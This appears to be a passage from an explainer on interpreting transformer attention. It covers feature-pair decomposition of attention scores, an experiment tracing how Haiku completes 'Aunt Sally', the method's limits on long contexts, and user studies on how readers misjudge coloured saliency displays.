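Here $x_q$ and $x_k$ are the residual vectors of the attending and attended tokens, and $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. The attending token's features have directions $u_i$ and strengths $a_i$, and the attended token's features have directions $v_j$ and strengths $b_j$. Each term is the contribution of one pair of features. The sum is exact when it also includes a bias and whatever the features fail to capture. Sorting the terms by size shows which feature pairs contribute most to the score.

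One example is a short text that mentions visiting Aunt Sally and breaks off after a second "Aunt". Haiku continues with "Sally". The attention map shows that some heads attend from the second "Aunt" to "Sally", but not why. The feature pairs suggest that these heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular.

"Sally" by itself doesn't carry the information that she is an aunt. Other heads attend from "Sally" to the "Aunt" before it, mostly because a feature for first names matches a feature for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr.". So the prediction depends on two attention links, and the feature pairs explain both.

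Kamath and colleagues tested this by picking the heads that contributed most to the link, between 3 and 10 percent of all heads, and reducing the aunt-or-uncle feature at "Sally" only where it entered those heads' keys. Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. They probably needed to change so many heads because others compensated. When they froze the attention of the remaining heads, changing fewer than half as many was enough.

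The method has several limits, most of which matter more for long texts:

- It explains scores, while the map shows weights, which depend on every competing token. Suppose a word scores 5 higher than all the others. Against 100 other tokens it gets a weight of 0.60, and against 32,000 it gets 0.005. The list of feature pairs would be the same in both cases.
- Finding the features that push attention away from other tokens still takes manual inspection.
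- Rotary position embedding changes scores in a way that isn't in the residual stream, so the features don't fully explain the effect of distance. If a text mentioned several aunts, a head might prefer the latest, and Kamath and colleagues leave that question open.
- The features miss part of each vector. In a multiple-choice example, this missing part kept them from tracing how the model recognized the correct answer.

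Luger and colleagues use examples that are a few sentences long. They write that there has been less research on heads that often attend over long distances than on other heads, and they would like to see HeadVis applied to long contexts.

### What people see in coloured text

HeadVis shows attention as coloured words, which are easier to read than a grid but can distort how important a word seems. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022) ran three user studies on whether features of a word change how readers interpret its colouring. One such feature is length, since a longer word has a larger coloured area. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) repeated the test with Wikipedia sentences and confirmed significant effects of word length, capitalization and how late in the session the sentence appeared. The effects occurred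 even when the colours were random. The colours in these studies represented importance scores other than attention, but the distortion comes from the display, so it probably affects attention too.

Seeing an attention map may not help people predict what a model will do. *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions* (2021) asked people to judge whether a model would answer a question about an image correctly. Those who saw an attention map did no better than those who saw only the image and the question. They tended to expect a right answer when the map highlighted the relevant part of the image, but Zhang and colleagues' experiment with image sinks suggests that such highlighting is a poor guide to whether the answer is right.
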